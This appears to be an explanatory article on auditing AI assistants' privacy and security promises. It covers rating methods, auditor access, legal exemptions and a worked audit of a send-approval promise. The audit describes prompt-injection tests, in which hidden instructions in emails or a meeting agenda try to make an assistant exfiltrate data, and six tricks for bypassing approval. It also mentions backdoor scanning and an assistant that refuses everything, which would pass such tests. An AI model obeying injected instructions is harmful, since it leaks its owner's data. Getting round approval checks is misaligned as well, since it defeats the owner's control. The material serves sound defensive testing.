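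Private Cloud Compute and Recall have identical ratings, although one is designed to delete requests and the other keeps months of screenshots. Chung and Badhe explain that their ratings are not a ranking. On memory, Apple gets level 2 for specifying that its servers keep nothing, and Microsoft gets it for specifying what Recall keeps and for how long. The method also counts evidence narrowly, so the published SOC 3 report on Apple's servers is E3 evidence about how Apple sets them up, but not about the assistant.

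Both authors work at Google. They used only public documents and didn't test any of the systems. They also excluded press coverage, so they rated Recall without considering the reports about Hagenah's tool. They don't seem to have favoured their employer, since AICore did no better than its competitors. But they left out Google's Private AI Compute, and the only other person who tried the ratings was a colleague at Google, who agreed with the author on 19 of 20. Twelve of those 20 ratings were in rows where all four systems got the same result, so the agreement is weaker support than it sounds.

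Their method also assumes that the vendor doesn't deliberately steal data or forge evidence. It can reveal a careless default or an unannounced change, but not a government order that the vendor carries out in secret.

### How much an auditor can see

An auditor with only documents can't get beyond questions about what a vendor has promised. Other kinds of access allow other tests:

| Access | Claims the auditor can test | Example |
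|---|---|---|
| Documents | Whether the vendor has made a promise, and whether it is specific enough to test | Chung and Badhe's ratings |
| A bought device | How the product behaves in ordinary use and under attack; whether a mute button cuts off the microphone | Giese and Luedtke's work on Ecovacs robots |
| Research hardware or software | Whether a protection still works when another part of the system is hostile | The altered Mac that Dittmar and colleagues used to study Private Cloud Compute |
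| Source code | Whether any route bypasses a check | Trail of Bits' audit of WhatsApp's AI servers |
| Live servers | Which software and settings the servers use, and how they respond to false input | Trail of Bits again |
| Model weights | Whether the model has certain kinds of backdoor | Microsoft's scanner |

An auditor with source code still needs the other kinds of access. For example, Dittmar and colleagues found by testing Apple's live service that it accepts tokens without a valid signature, which reading Apple's published code could not have confirmed. Conversely, a tester who sends requests to a server can't find a hidden route that none of the requests use.

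Access also has little value if nobody uses it. Chung and Badhe treat the Virtual Research Environment for Apple's servers as E2 evidence until somebody runs an experiment in it.

### Permission to look, and who pays

A researcher who buys a device may still need legal permission to take its software apart. In the United States, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act generally forbids bypassing the technical locks on copyrighted software. The Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions for three years at a time, and has repeatedly granted one for good-faith security research. To qualify, the researcher must have obtained the device lawfully and work in a way designed to avoid harm.

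In 2024 the Librarian renewed that exemption but refused a new one for research into the trustworthiness of AI systems, such as tests for bias. The US Copyright Office had concluded that the obstacles researchers described came mainly from companies' control over their online services, and that an exemption from this law wouldn't remove them. For instance, a company can close a researcher's account for breaking its terms of use.

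A researcher who bypasses a lock to test whether a stranger's message can hijack the assistant is looking for a security flaw, so the exemption probably applies. If she is testing whether the assistant oversteps its instructions without an attacker, that may not legally count as looking for a security flaw, even though the danger to the owner can be the same. If the model runs on the vendor's servers, an exemption for devices gives her no right to examine it there.

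A vendor that gives an auditor permission to test its device usually also pays the auditor. Giese calls Ecovacs a "victim" because it paid for an assessment that should have found more. That is generous, because Giese had also told the company about the flaws and it was slow to fix them. But he is right that a company buying a certificate may not be able to judge the quality of the assessment. A maker that mainly wants the certificate also has little reason to look for a stricter tester.

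Under the Cyber Resilience Act, the maker still chooses the body that assesses its product when an outside assessment is needed. The maker has to declare that it hasn't made the same application to another body, so it can't apply to several at once and keep the most favorable result, but it can start with the most lenient one. Publishing the report helps, as with the paid audits of Google's and Meta's AI servers, because readers can see what the auditors examined and which problems the company left unfixed. A regulator could go further by choosing the auditor and having the maker pay into a common fund.

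### How to audit one promise

Suppose a vendor promises that its assistant cannot send a message without the owner's approval. An auditor would first have to define the terms. "Message" should include texts, emails, calendar invitations, shared documents and scheduled messages. An assistant can even leak information by opening a web address that contains it, such as a link ending in the owner's bank balance. "Approval" should mean that the owner saw the specific recipient and text and approved both. To define "cannot", the auditor has to list the threats the promise covers. In this example, the auditor assumes that the model may be hijacked, mistaken or badly trained, but that the operating system works and the vendor is honest.

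The audit could then go like this:

1. **List the routes.** From the documents and the device, the auditor lists every way the assistant can send something. Suppose there are 14. The vendor has to say which piece of software asks for approval on each route.
2. **Test bought phones.** The auditor sets up invented accounts and controls every recipient's inbox. Some test emails contain hidden instructions to send a secret phrase to an outside address. The auditor checks whether the phrase arrives.
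3. **Replace the model.** On research hardware, the auditor swaps the model for a simple program that always tries to send without permission. On each route it tries six tricks: sending without asking, sending after the owner says no, changing the message after she approves it, using one approval twice, pressing the approval button itself and covering the prompt with other text. That makes 84 tests.
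4. **Read the source code.** The auditor looks for any route missing from the list and for settings that turn off the approval check. The auditor also confirms that the phones in shops run this code, ideally by rebuilding it and comparing the hashes.
5. **Examine the servers.** If the vendor's servers can log in to the owner's email account, they may be able to send a message without involving her phone at all. A perfect check on the phone would then be useless for that route.

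Chung and Badhe describe a hypothetical audit similar to step 2, in which an assistant prepares for a meeting and a stranger has planted an instruction in the agenda. In 12 runs, the assistant has 48 opportunities to use forbidden data and uses none of it. They would still call this result inconclusive unless the auditor had decided beforehand what the tests would cover and repeated them after changes. Their caution is justified, because even if all 48 opportunities were independent, the true failure rate could be as high as about 6%. They measure task completion separately, because an assistant that refuses everything would pass every test of this kind.

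Step 3 gives much stronger evidence because the auditor doesn't have to guess which words might fool the model. The substitute program already behaves as badly as it can, so the step tests whether ordinary software stops it. If approval depends on the model recognising that it is about to send a message, replacing the model removes the check and the promise fails. The vendor could then claim at most that the assistant rarely sends messages without approval. Because the test replaces the model, the auditor doesn't need the model's weights to test this promise, although they would help to estimate how often the owner will see unwanted prompts.

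Suppose the check stops the program on 12 routes, but calendar invitations and shared documents go out without approval. The promise is then false as written, and the vendor can either add the check to those two routes or tell owners about the exception. Either way, the auditor should publish the list of routes, the tests, the assumptions about attackers and the measurement of the tested software.

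The next update may add a fifteenth route. The vendor can rerun the 84 tests automatically, but they cover only the routes already on the list, so somebody also has to read the changed code to look for new routes.
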